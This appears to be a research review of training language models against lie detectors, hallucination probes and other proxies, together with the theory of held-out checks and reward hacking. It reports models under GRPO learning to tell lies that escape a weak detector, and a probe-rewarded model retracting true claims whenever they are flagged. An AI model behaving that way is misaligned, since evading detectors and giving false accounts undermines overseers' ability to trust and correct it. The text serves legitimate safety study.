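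A developer could skip the detector and send random responses to experts. If experts check a share c of the responses, a lie earns 2 − 3c on average. Cundy and Gleave compared the two approaches using the same number of expert labels for each, including those needed to fit the detector. They assumed 120,000 responses and a detection rate of 80%. Their printed figures for random checks don't match their formula, so the table gives recalculated ones.

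| Share of responses that are lies | Lies used to fit the detector | Expert labels | Reward for a lie, detector | Reward for a lie, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | −0.40 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | −0.40 | 1.55 |

Random checks are enough to make honesty earn more reward than lying in the first case, and just enough in the second. In the third, where lies are rare and the developer uses far fewer labels, honesty earns more only with the detector. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use something like SOLiD, provided that the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.

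### How often the trained models lied

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned each model on the responses the labellers had chosen. They then trained it further with either DPO, which uses the fixed pairs in the dataset, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own responses and a reward model, trained on the labellers' choices, scores them.

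GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The table shows the results for three trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, and for the original Llama.

| Model | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With an accurate detector, GRPO made the model more honest than it was before training. With a weaker one, the model lied almost all the time, and nearly all of its lies escaped the detector used in labelling. The change was abrupt. Cundy and Gleave write that deception exceeded 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%, but in an appendix they put the change nearer 60%. The exact boundary is uncertain, but it is well above one third, the detection rate at which honesty starts to earn more reward than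 lying on average.

With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detection rate fell and stayed below 25% at realistic rates.

Many lies from the 93% model scored below the detector's threshold but still higher than truthful responses. A developer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also have flagged more honest responses.

### Why the detection rate matters so much

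The outcome flips at a detection rate of around 70%, more likely because the reward model has fewer examples from which to learn that some lies are preferred than because a better detector lowers the average reward for lying. The average reward cannot explain the flip, since lying already earns less than the truth at that rate. The reward model's training data include 17,550 lies that escape detection at a rate of 70%, but only 585 at 99%. The labels are also noisy, because the labeller rejects even an escaped lie 27% of the time. If the reward model can't distinguish escaped lies from flagged ones, it gives all lies a low score, and GRPO then makes the model more honest.

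Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model, which learned from the exact rewards of +2, +1 and −1 instead of the noisy choices. As expected, it was better at exploiting the detector's mistakes. According to the paper's appendix, models trained with it needed a detection rate above about 75% to become honest, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. A detector that is accurate enough today may therefore be inadequate for a developer with a better reward model.

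The stronger reward model correctly identified about 55% of the lies that escaped the detector when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. The trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% at the lower detection rate to about 25% at the higher one. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this modest change in the reward model could by itself cause such a large change in behaviour. Reinforcement learning might amplify the effect, since a small advantage in reward can make a response many times more likely.

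### How exploration finds the lies that escape

Exploration means trying responses that the training data doesn't contain. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven truthful responses score 1 and one undetected lie scores 2. The average is 1.125, so the lie is 0.875 above it and each truthful response is 0.125 below. If 5% of the model's responses are such lies, at least one will appear among the eight on about 34% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁸). Training makes these lies more common, so later rounds reward more of them.

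DPO has no such loop, because it trains on one truthful and one deceptive response per prompt, both written in advance, and gets no feedback on how a different lie would have scored. At a detection rate of 82%, the labelling formula marks the lie as preferred in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its responses. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns how often lies are preferred but mostly not which ones.

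DPO is safer here, but partly because it changes the model less. At lower detection rates, its deception rate of just under 25% was about the same as the original model's 22%, so DPO avoided the worst outcome without making the model more honest. DPO also tends to produce weaker models than reinforcement learning, which gives developers a reason to avoid it.

### The KL penalty and the model it refers to

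The KL penalty limits how far GRPO can move the model from its fine-tuned starting point. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of responses were undetected lies when Cundy and Gleave set the penalty's weight, β, below 0.05. Deception fell toward zero as they raised β. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β made much less difference.

The formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty shows why the penalty's weight, β, can matter so much. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 95% of the time and writes an undetected lie 5% of the time, and the reward model scores that lie 0.3 higher than the truth. The optimal model's odds of lying are then (5/95) × exp(0.3/β).

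| β | Share of lies in the best possible model |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

If the reward model had learned the full advantage of 1 point, the share would be over 99.9% at β = 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used. A moderate penalty can therefore keep a model honest only if the reward model has learned just a small advantage for lying, or if training stops well before the optimum.

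Developers may not want a strong penalty, because it also limits what the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use lower and lower values of β. In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted β automatically to keep the KL divergence near 0.15, twice the 0.075 reported for a final training run of Olmo 3, an open language model. They cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that a strong enough KL penalty can prevent evasion even when a deception probe's score is part of the reward.

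The penalty also helps only if the reference model is honest. The original Llama had already learned to be honest in earlier training, and results might differ for a model that hadn't. The reference model is a version of Llama fine-tuned on the labellers' choices, some of which are lies. Cundy and Gleave found that this fine-tuning barely increased lying, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found a clear increase when they repeated the procedure on the same Llama model with a detection rate of 70%.

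| Stage | Deceptive by Cundy and Gleave's judging instructions | Deceptive by stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| After fine-tuning on chosen responses | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

The two columns come from the same 200 responses at each stage. Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it. The judge given the stricter instructions also counts any attempt to make the reader believe something the information doesn't support. A person who didn't know which judge had made which judgment reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the stricter judge in 28 of 33 cases for the final model.

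The gap between the columns grew from 6.5 to 16.5 points over training. Judging with the original instructions missed more deception after training than before, even though those instructions had no part in the reward. Cundy and Gleave's deception rates may therefore be too low, particularly for the models that learned to evade the detector.

### Evasion in the text, not in the activations

Cundy and Gleave checked for lies by running the detector on the original model's activations, even when a trained model had written the response. The original model never changes, so the score depends only on the text. A trained model therefore had to write different lies to lower the score. It couldn't do so by changing how it represented lies internally, as the models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe had done.

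Applying the detector this way leaves open whether the lies could have been detected from the trained model's own activations. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave ran the same detector on the activations of three trained models. But that detector could miss lies that the trained models had come to represent differently, so Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model's activations, using models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the same labelled examples as before. They then recalculated the share of responses that were undetected lies. The results agreed with the original detector's within the margin of error at every detection rate, so being out of date was not why the original detector missed lies. A probe fitted to examples of the trained model's own lies might do better, but this check didn't include one.

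### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. Accurate detectors again led to mostly honest models, while weaker detectors led to more deception. Deception changed more gradually with the detection rate than in the earlier study, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute mainly to controlling the KL divergence differently and training the reward model for less time. The sharp change near a 70% detection rate may therefore be specific to the earlier set-up. Cundy and Gleave helped write the follow-up, so it is not an independent replication.

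At a detection rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend held for both model families at high detection rates, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run.

Some of this improvement has little to do with the detector. Before this training, the judge rated about 80% of the smallest models' responses as deceptive, compared with less than 20% for the largest. Small models often make up details that aren't in the background information, and the judge counts these as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a trained model's deception rate depended about equally on how deceptive its reference model was and on how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies.

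At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, which increased the incentive to deceive. But larger reference models were more honest, and this outweighed the stronger incentive. The overall trend is encouraging, but it could reverse if reward models keep improving after reference models have become about as honest as they can be.

### Detectors fitted to the wrong examples

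In these main experiments, the detector learned from the same kind of conversation that it later judged. A developer may have no labelled lies for the task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted detectors to MASK, a dataset that puts models under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, a set of simple true and false statements. The trained models were about as honest as before, but the detectors flagged far more honest responses. The table, from their summary of the study, shows the share of honest responses flagged at a detection rate of 90%.

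| Detector fitted to | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on other models' writing but applied to the model's own responses. At high detection rates, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter model flagged more than half of the truthful responses.

In standard SOLiD, these mistakes cost money but don't distort the rewards, because the expert recognises the truth. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, has no expert at this stage and gives every flagged response −1. If the detector flags a share f of truthful responses, the truth then earns 1 − 2f on average. Honesty pays on average only if

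t > (1 + 2f) / 3

With f = 1%, the detection rate must be above 34%. With f = 50%, it must be above 67%.

Cundy and Gleave saw more deception in one SOLiD-Defer run with a detection rate of about 95%, and suspected that the reward model had learned something about the detector from its false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect, even with a detector that caught 99% of lies and flagged about half of the truthful responses. The formula suggests why the method could work despite so many false alarms, since with that detector the truth earned about 0 on average and a lie earned about −0.97.

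### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the lies used to fit and test these detectors came from a language model told to write them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared such lies with those that Llama models wrote without being told to deceive. For each conversation, they checked whether the detector scored the deceptive response higher than the truthful one, which would happen half the time by chance. It happened 90% to 100% of the time for instructed lies, but only 53% to 72% of the time for uninstructed ones, depending on the model and the detector's training data.

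At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to, and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. At those rates, a lie would receive an average reward of 1.73 for the smaller model and 1.94 for the larger one under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, compared with 1 for the truth.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The uninstructed lies were subtle, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did, so the judge may have been wrong to call some of them deceptive. The sample was also small, with only 271 uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 122 from the larger. But a model in reinforcement learning writes its responses without being told to lie, so the detector's success rate on uninstructed lies matters more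 than its rate on DolusChat. A developer who relied on the 99% rate there could reward the model for a kind of lie that the detector almost never flags.

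## Hallucination probes used as rewards

A probe's score can also serve as the reward itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach a language model to correct or withdraw false claims in its own answers. They report a 58% fall in false claims when the trained model ran with a monitor that checked its answers as it wrote them. Without the monitor, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells a platform for inspecting and changing AI models and so has a commercial interest in the result.

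A hallucination is a false claim that a model presents as fact. Earlier research found that a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is wrong, even when the model states it confidently. If a model regularly leaves out this information, it is biased in the sense used here, because the principal would want to know it.

### How the probes find doubtful claims

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues gave it about 21,000 questions from Longfact++, a dataset covering subjects such as biography, law and medicine, and asked for answers full of specific facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked each one up on the web twice. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of about 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported,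 22.9% were unsupported, and the rest were undecided.

The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. Both are small neural networks rather than weighted sums. The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends. The classification probe then estimates the probability that the marked claim is false, and the monitor flags the claim if that probability exceeds 0.7. On claims that Gemini had marked, the classification probe's AUC was 0.94.

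### How the model earns its reward

When the monitor flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt stating that the claim may be false. It then writes a short continuation that maintains, corrects or withdraws the claim. In one example, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, then added that he had actually won seven. To withdraw a claim, the model might write that it isn't familiar with a paper it has just cited and that the reader should check the citation.

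Two more probes grade these responses, one for corrections and one for withdrawals. Prasad and colleagues trained them on the original Gemma's attempts, which Gemini had graded. Only 14.7% of the original model's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69.4% of its withdrawals targeted the right mistake. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score

where the original Gemma judges legibility and relevance. Because the reward is a product, a high probe score can't make up for an unreadable response. Maintaining a claim earns nothing.

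During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. Each of the 360 training steps used 1,024 flagged claims and therefore 32,768 responses. Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers multiplied the reward for withdrawals by 0.65 and added an adjustable term that pushed the model toward 60% corrections and 40% withdrawals.

The method is appealing because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the responses from the first 300 steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. This excludes the cost of labelling the data used to fit the probes.

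### Reading from a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma and not the model being trained. The copy processes the text of a response, and the probe scores the copy's activations:

score = p(h⁰(text))

Here h⁰(text) stands for the frozen copy's activations and p for the probe. The trained model's weights don't appear in the formula, so the model can change its score only by changing what it writes. Suppose one response scores 0.8 and another 0.3, and the model writes the higher-scoring one with probability q. Its average score is 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises only if q does. If the probe read the trained model's activations instead, a change in those activations could raise the second response's score from 0.3 to 0.8 with no change in the text.

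Reinforcement learning treats each reward as a fixed number, so it puts little direct pressure on the activations in either case, as with ranking by a probe. The activations could still drift as a side effect of training, but the frozen copy prevents that drift from affecting the reward.

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the paper, says that the frozen copy allows training to scale without the model learning to evade the monitors. This claim is too strong, because a model can still evade a probe by writing false text that the frozen copy represents as true.

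### What the 58% consists of

Gemini also judged the results, on 999 test questions about biography, medicine, law and citations. The baseline is the original Gemma answering without a monitor, which made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The averages in the researchers' results show how the full system reduces this number:

- The trained model makes 15.8 false claims per answer on its own.
- When the monitor interrupts it and inserts its corrections and withdrawals into the answer, it makes 9.6.
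- The corrections and withdrawals resolve 3.1 of those, which leaves 6.5.
- The model also wrongly challenges 0.9 true claims per answer, which the researchers count as errors, so the total is 7.4.

A resolved claim stays in the text, with the correction or withdrawal directly after it.

The table compares this system with simpler ones. Each number is a percentage of the original model's false claims. "Later claims" is the drop in false claims that occurs because inserting responses into the answer changes what the model writes next.

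| Set-up | Model alone | Later claims | Claims resolved, minus true claims challenged | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitor | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuned model with monitor | about −1 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 39.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, responses not inserted | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, responses inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| The same, using the best of 32 responses | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

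More than half of the 58% therefore needs no training. The original Gemma made about a quarter fewer false claims once the monitor began to interrupt it, even though it resolved only about 21% of the false claims the monitor caught. The interruptions themselves seem to reduce later false claims, whether or not the model's corrections are good.

Training added about 26 points to this, and choosing the best of 32 responses added 1.4. Training also helps when the responses are left out of the answer. The fall, calculated the same way, is then about 6% for the original model and 31.4% for the trained one.

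After outside readers asked for a full comparison with fine-tuning, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data used to fit the reward probes. The number of training steps suggests that they used only the successful responses. This single run did clearly worse than reinforcement learning, so the probes seem to contribute more than the labelled examples alone. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had also used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model then hallucinated more.

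### Whether the probes still work afterwards

The monitor still worked well after training. The results imply that it caught about 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's when responses were not inserted into the answer. With responses inserted, it caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and about 85% of its flags were right. These figures all use the same cut-off of 0.7, so a general drop in scores would have shown up in them, though not in an AUC.

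However, no reward depended on the monitor's scores. The scores only determined which claims the model had to reconsider, so the monitor was similar to a held-out probe. Such probes often still work after ordinary training, so this result doesn't show what happens to a probe that training optimises against.

The reward probes are a harder test. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 responses, running them first on the frozen copy and then on the trained model. The model corrected and withdrew almost the same shares of false claims either way, so training hadn't changed its representations in a way that affected how the probes ranked responses. But if the model had learned to write false claims that the probes scored as true on the frozen copy, the probes would probably have made the same mistake on the trained model, and this comparison would not have shown it.

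Goodfire also cites the benefit of choosing among responses at test time as evidence that the probes' signal is robust. The graph showing large gains used responses from the original model. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 points more often than choices based on Gemma's own grades. For the trained model, choosing the best of 32 candidates raised the share of caught false claims that it resolved only slightly, from about 56% to 58%. Perhaps the trained model's candidates are all of similar quality, or the probes can no longer tell good ones from bad. Comparing the probes' scores with Gemini's grades for candidates that address the same claim would show which explanation is right.

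### Failures that pass through the text

A model could reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall. Prasad and colleagues checked for this. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 for the original. With responses inserted, the number fell to 59.1. At the original model's error rate, about 16.3 of those 59.1 claims would be false, but the actual number was 9.6, so the drop in claims explains only a small part of the improvement.

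Vagueness is harder to rule out. When Gemini compared answers from the two models for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so that model's ordinary answers don't seem to have become vaguer. But the comparison left out the inserted corrections, and the reward applied to those. Some corrections replace a specific falsehood with a safe generality. In one, the model wrote that a 2010 cancer study it had cited didn't exist and that numerous studies supported the general idea. Gemini graded this as fixed. Removing the invented study helps the reader, but the correction still gives no source for the claim.

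The reward can also favour a false correction that the frozen copy rates as plausible. In an illustration of the probes, one failed correction scored 0.003 and another scored 0.785, which would have received almost as much reward as a good correction. Gemini's web searches exposed many such errors in the final test. Of the false claims that the monitor caught in the full system, the model corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and left 42% unresolved. For example, it withdrew the title of a memoir it had invented for the comedian Marc Maron, then wrongly added that he had never published a book.

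The monitor and the reward probes can use only the knowledge contained in Gemma's activations. If Gemma is confidently wrong, the monitor will probably miss the false claim, and the reward probe may give a higher score to a correction that repeats the mistake. Many of the 44% of false claims that the monitor missed in the full system may be of this kind. A model trained this way can get better at expressing its doubts without correcting the mistakes it is confident about.

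### Giving in to every flag

The detailed results show the clearest side effect. The table shows how the model handled flagged claims at different points in training, when its responses were not inserted into the answer. The last row uses the best of 32 responses, and the others use a single one.

| Training step | False claims corrected | False claims properly withdrawn | True claims maintained |
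|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 0% |
| 360 | 23% | 32% | 0% |

By step 60, the model had learned to withdraw claims, which was the easiest way to earn reward. The share of corrections rose later, presumably because of the term that pushes the model toward a 60:40 mix. The probes alone might have produced a model that mostly withdraws what it has written.

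The original model maintained 37% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, while the trained model maintained almost none. Because the reward gives no credit for maintaining a claim, the model has learned to agree that a flagged claim is wrong whether or not it is. In one test answer, it retracted a faulty citation and also its claim that Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known machine-learning algorithm, exists.

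How much this matters depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right. The trained model resolves about 58% of the false claims the monitor catches and wrongly challenges every true claim the monitor flags. If the precision is x, the model removes more errors than it adds only when 0.58x is greater than 1 − x, which requires x to be above about 63%. The monitor's precision was 85%, well above this threshold, but it might fall below it on unfamiliar subjects.

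A model with this habit might also back down when a user questions a true claim, which would be sycophancy. The standard benchmarks that Prasad and colleagues ran don't test for this. On nine of the ten, the trained model's score was within a point of the original's, and on MMLU it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these scores are weak evidence about whether training damaged the model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers measured only 23.3% for the original Gemma, while Google reports 83.8%. They suggest that differences in prompting and in how their software extracted answers may explain the gap.

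In about 3% of answers, the inserted responses disrupted the text. When asked about a real Supreme Court case, for example, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and repeatedly retracting its statements.

### The judge and the evidence from other studies

Gemini graded both the examples used to fit the probes and the final results. If its grades led the probes to reward some kind of bad correction, the final test would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's judgments by hand but don't report how often they agreed. A test with human fact-checkers or a different judge would be stronger evidence.

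Other experiments support using a frozen copy but also show its limits. When researchers in Zurich and Tübingen penalised a fixed probe's score on the model in training, the score reached its target but the model kept giving harmful answers. Applying the probe to a frozen copy prevents this failure. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the lie detector also read the original model, but some trained models still learned to write lies that it missed.

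One likely reason the outcomes differ is that in the lie-detector experiments, an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth. Here, a false correction has no such advantage and earns a high reward only if the probe misjudges it. If a developer also rewarded the model for pleasing users, the reward could again favour falsehood, because users may prefer a confident false claim to a withdrawal.

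The training was also fairly short, and its details are not entirely clear. The main text says the model in training writes the responses, but an appendix says the original model writes the corrections. If the appendix is right, the trained model had less chance to find text that evades the probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, but accept that more training might change this.

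They hope to apply the method to sycophancy next. That would require labels showing when agreement is justified, just as the hallucination probes needed millions of claims that Gemini could check on the web. If nobody can check the advice a model gives, a developer would have to fit the probes to questions with known answers and rely on them to work on uncheckable advice too.

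## What a measure kept out of training can show

A held-out proxy is a bias proxy that has no influence on training, so a developer can use it to check the result. Such checks exposed several of the failures described so far, for example when Gonen and Goldberg clustered edited word vectors whose gender component was zero. For this check to work, the held-out proxy must also make its mistakes in different cases from the measure used in training.

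### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose a developer trains 100 models until all of them pass a consistency test, and 60 of them are still biased. A second test passes every unbiased model and, in general, only 10% of biased ones. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, about 6 of the 60 biased models pass the second test along with the 40 unbiased ones, so the share of biased models among those that pass drops from 60% to 13%. If both tests make the same mistakes, all 60 biased models pass and the developer learns nothing from the second test.

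The developer can't tell from the 10% figure which of these will happen, because that figure applies to biased models in general, and these 60 are the ones that passed the first test.

For the same reason, a proxy is a poor final check once a developer has trained on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using such proxies in training, points out that any misbehaviour that remains is mostly of a kind the proxy doesn't detect. The essay adds that being held out is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much the second proxy's failures overlap with those of the proxy used in training.

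### Five kinds of held-out proxy

The table ranks five kinds of held-out proxy by how much their errors are likely to differ from those of the training proxy, starting with the weakest.

| Held-out proxy | What it can reveal | Errors it may share with the trained proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Another probe of the same design | The model evades one probe's particular weights | Wrong labels, and anything this type of probe cannot detect |
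| Retrained probe | The model represents the property differently | Wrong labels, and anything this type of probe cannot detect |
| New cue type or position | Training worked only on the trained cue | Any error that is the same under every cue |
| A different kind of test, such as decisions instead of activations | The bias remains in behaviour or has moved | Errors of a shared judge or shared labels |
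| Questions whose answers become known later | Any systematic error on those questions | Very few |

The order is only rough. Two probes of the same design can have quite different weights, but both will score polite insults as harmless if a researcher fits them to labels that do. A retrained probe has the same weakness, although it can follow a change in the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz used both kinds of probe, and neither could have replaced their count of toxic responses.

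New cues test a different part of the model's behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues moved the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, for example, most of ACT's benefit disappeared.

Different kinds of tests usually fail for different reasons. A probe may fail because the model's activations have changed, and a test of hiring decisions may fail because its job applications are unrealistic. There is little reason to expect both failures in the same model. But tests that look different can share a source of error, such as Gemini's grades in the hallucination experiments.

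The best check uses questions whose answers become known later, because the advice can then be compared with the truth. The forecaster that adds 0.1 to one party's chances passes the negation check, but the bias will eventually show in its record. If the party wins about half of 100 separate elections, the forecasts will average about 60%. The party's share of wins varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 100 elections are just enough to reveal this 10-point bias. Detecting a 2-point bias would take about 2,500 elections.

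These answers arrive after the principal has acted on the advice. The questions that resolve quickly may also differ from the ones that matter most, and if a model was trained after the events, its training data may already include the answers.

### How selection uses up a held-out proxy

A developer who never trains on a test may still use it to choose between finished models. The chosen model's score is then too high on average, because a model is more likely to be chosen when the test's errors raise its score.

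As in the earlier example of Goodhart's law, suppose a model's score is its true quality plus a measurement error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model's expected true quality is then half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 models therefore scores 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 on average, and half of that is true quality.

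| Models compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Choosing by the test helps, since the top-scoring model of 100 is well above average. But the score exaggerates the improvement, and the exaggeration grows with the number of models. It is also much larger when the test is less reliable. If the error has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the top-scoring model of 100 has, on average, a score of about 7.9 and a true quality of only 0.8.

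A second test that wasn't used to choose the model can correct the exaggeration if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error variance as in the table, it would give the model chosen from 100 an average score of 1.8, which matches its true quality. The average would be 2.7 if the two tests' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 3.5 again if the errors were identical.

A developer who keeps several bias measures out of training can use some of them to choose between models and save at least one for a final test. If the developer dislikes the result of that test and changes the training in response, the developer has used that measure for selection too.

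### Retraining until the test passes

A developer might retrain until a model passes the held-out test, instead of comparing a fixed number of models. Suppose the pass mark in the calculation above is 2. About 8% of models pass, so the developer needs about 13 attempts on average. Models that pass have an average score of 2.6 and an average true quality of 1.3. If the attempts are independent and the developer already knows how good the models tend to be, these averages don't depend on the number of attempts.

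Matt MacDermott uses a similar set-up in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. In his example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. 90% of aligned models pass a test, as do 10% of misaligned ones. A small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would make the model pass.

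If the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects a model that passes to have about a 10% chance of being aligned, no better than before. This is his judgement about how training tends to go, not a proof. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

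He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate "I want a million pounds". Someone who stops strangers to ask will probably find a real French speaker. Someone who advertises the phrase in advance, with a large prize for translating it, will mostly find people who have looked it up.

The advantage depends on having reasonable ideas and a reasonable test. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. In MacDermott's main example, adding a second test as accurate as the first would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, but a test with identical errors would leave it at 50%.

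*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on the test can still be the better choice. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of being aligned after passing = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)

Training on the test can change both the odds that a model is aligned before the test and the ratio by which a pass multiplies those odds. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the final odds are even. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, which lowers the ratio to 1, but also raises the share of aligned models to 60%. A model that passes then has a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%, even though the test no longer provides any information. According to the reply, this could happen if the developer trains on the test early, while the model is too weak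 to fake a pass, and if the values it learns at that stage persist.

Training on a poor test can also do harm. The reply's example is a test that favours models that admit few mistakes. A mostly honest model with some small faults would be less likely to pass than a dishonest model that never admits any.

The attempts may also not be independent, according to the reply. The same people usually come up with all the ideas, and successive runs may differ only in a few settings, so each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too. Suppose the developer uses MacDermott's test and thinks it equally likely that 50% or 2% of its models will be aligned. If the first model passes, it has a 76% chance of being aligned. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only a 30% chance. A report that a model passed a held-out test should therefore include how many earlier models failed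 it.

Cost is another limit. In MacDermott's main example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. A developer who can afford only one final run can use the test to decide against releasing the model, but not to get a better one. The reply recommends using good tests on cheap trial runs to learn which training methods work.

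MacDermott accepts that real developers don't try ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to the test this way, but he says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test. That seems plausible, because a developer who compares a few dozen models gets only a few dozen scores, whereas training can use the score to adjust every weight at every step.

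### Proxies that cannot be gamed

The danger would disappear if improving the proxy could never make the true goal worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They consider policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are the tokens or responses it writes. J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

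J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Their main theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all of its policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value and so can't be used to choose between them.

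The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose reward is within some fixed distance of the best possible. A developer therefore can't avoid the result by considering only good policies.

Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why. The true reward is 1 for each room the robot cleans out of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy doesn't count the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more counted room adds at least as much true reward as cleaning the kitchen. This changes if the robot can clean a room only some of the time. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it earns 1 on both measures. Another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns 0.9 on the proxy but a true reward of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy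 higher. Average rewards are weighted sums, and if two sums use different weights, some small change will usually raise one and lower the other.

The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, such as 100 finished models that a developer chooses among. As long as the policies don't all behave identically, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. But the theorem only shows that such a proxy exists, and the developer's test is unlikely to be one. In the selection example with equal variances, the score ranks a random pair of models in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

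The theorem for open sets doesn't strictly cover a language model. The model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts, so every policy it can represent has small variations that it can't represent. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without an open subset allow unhackable proxies. A probe that reads the trained model's activations also falls outside the theorem, because its score depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model fits the assumptions better.

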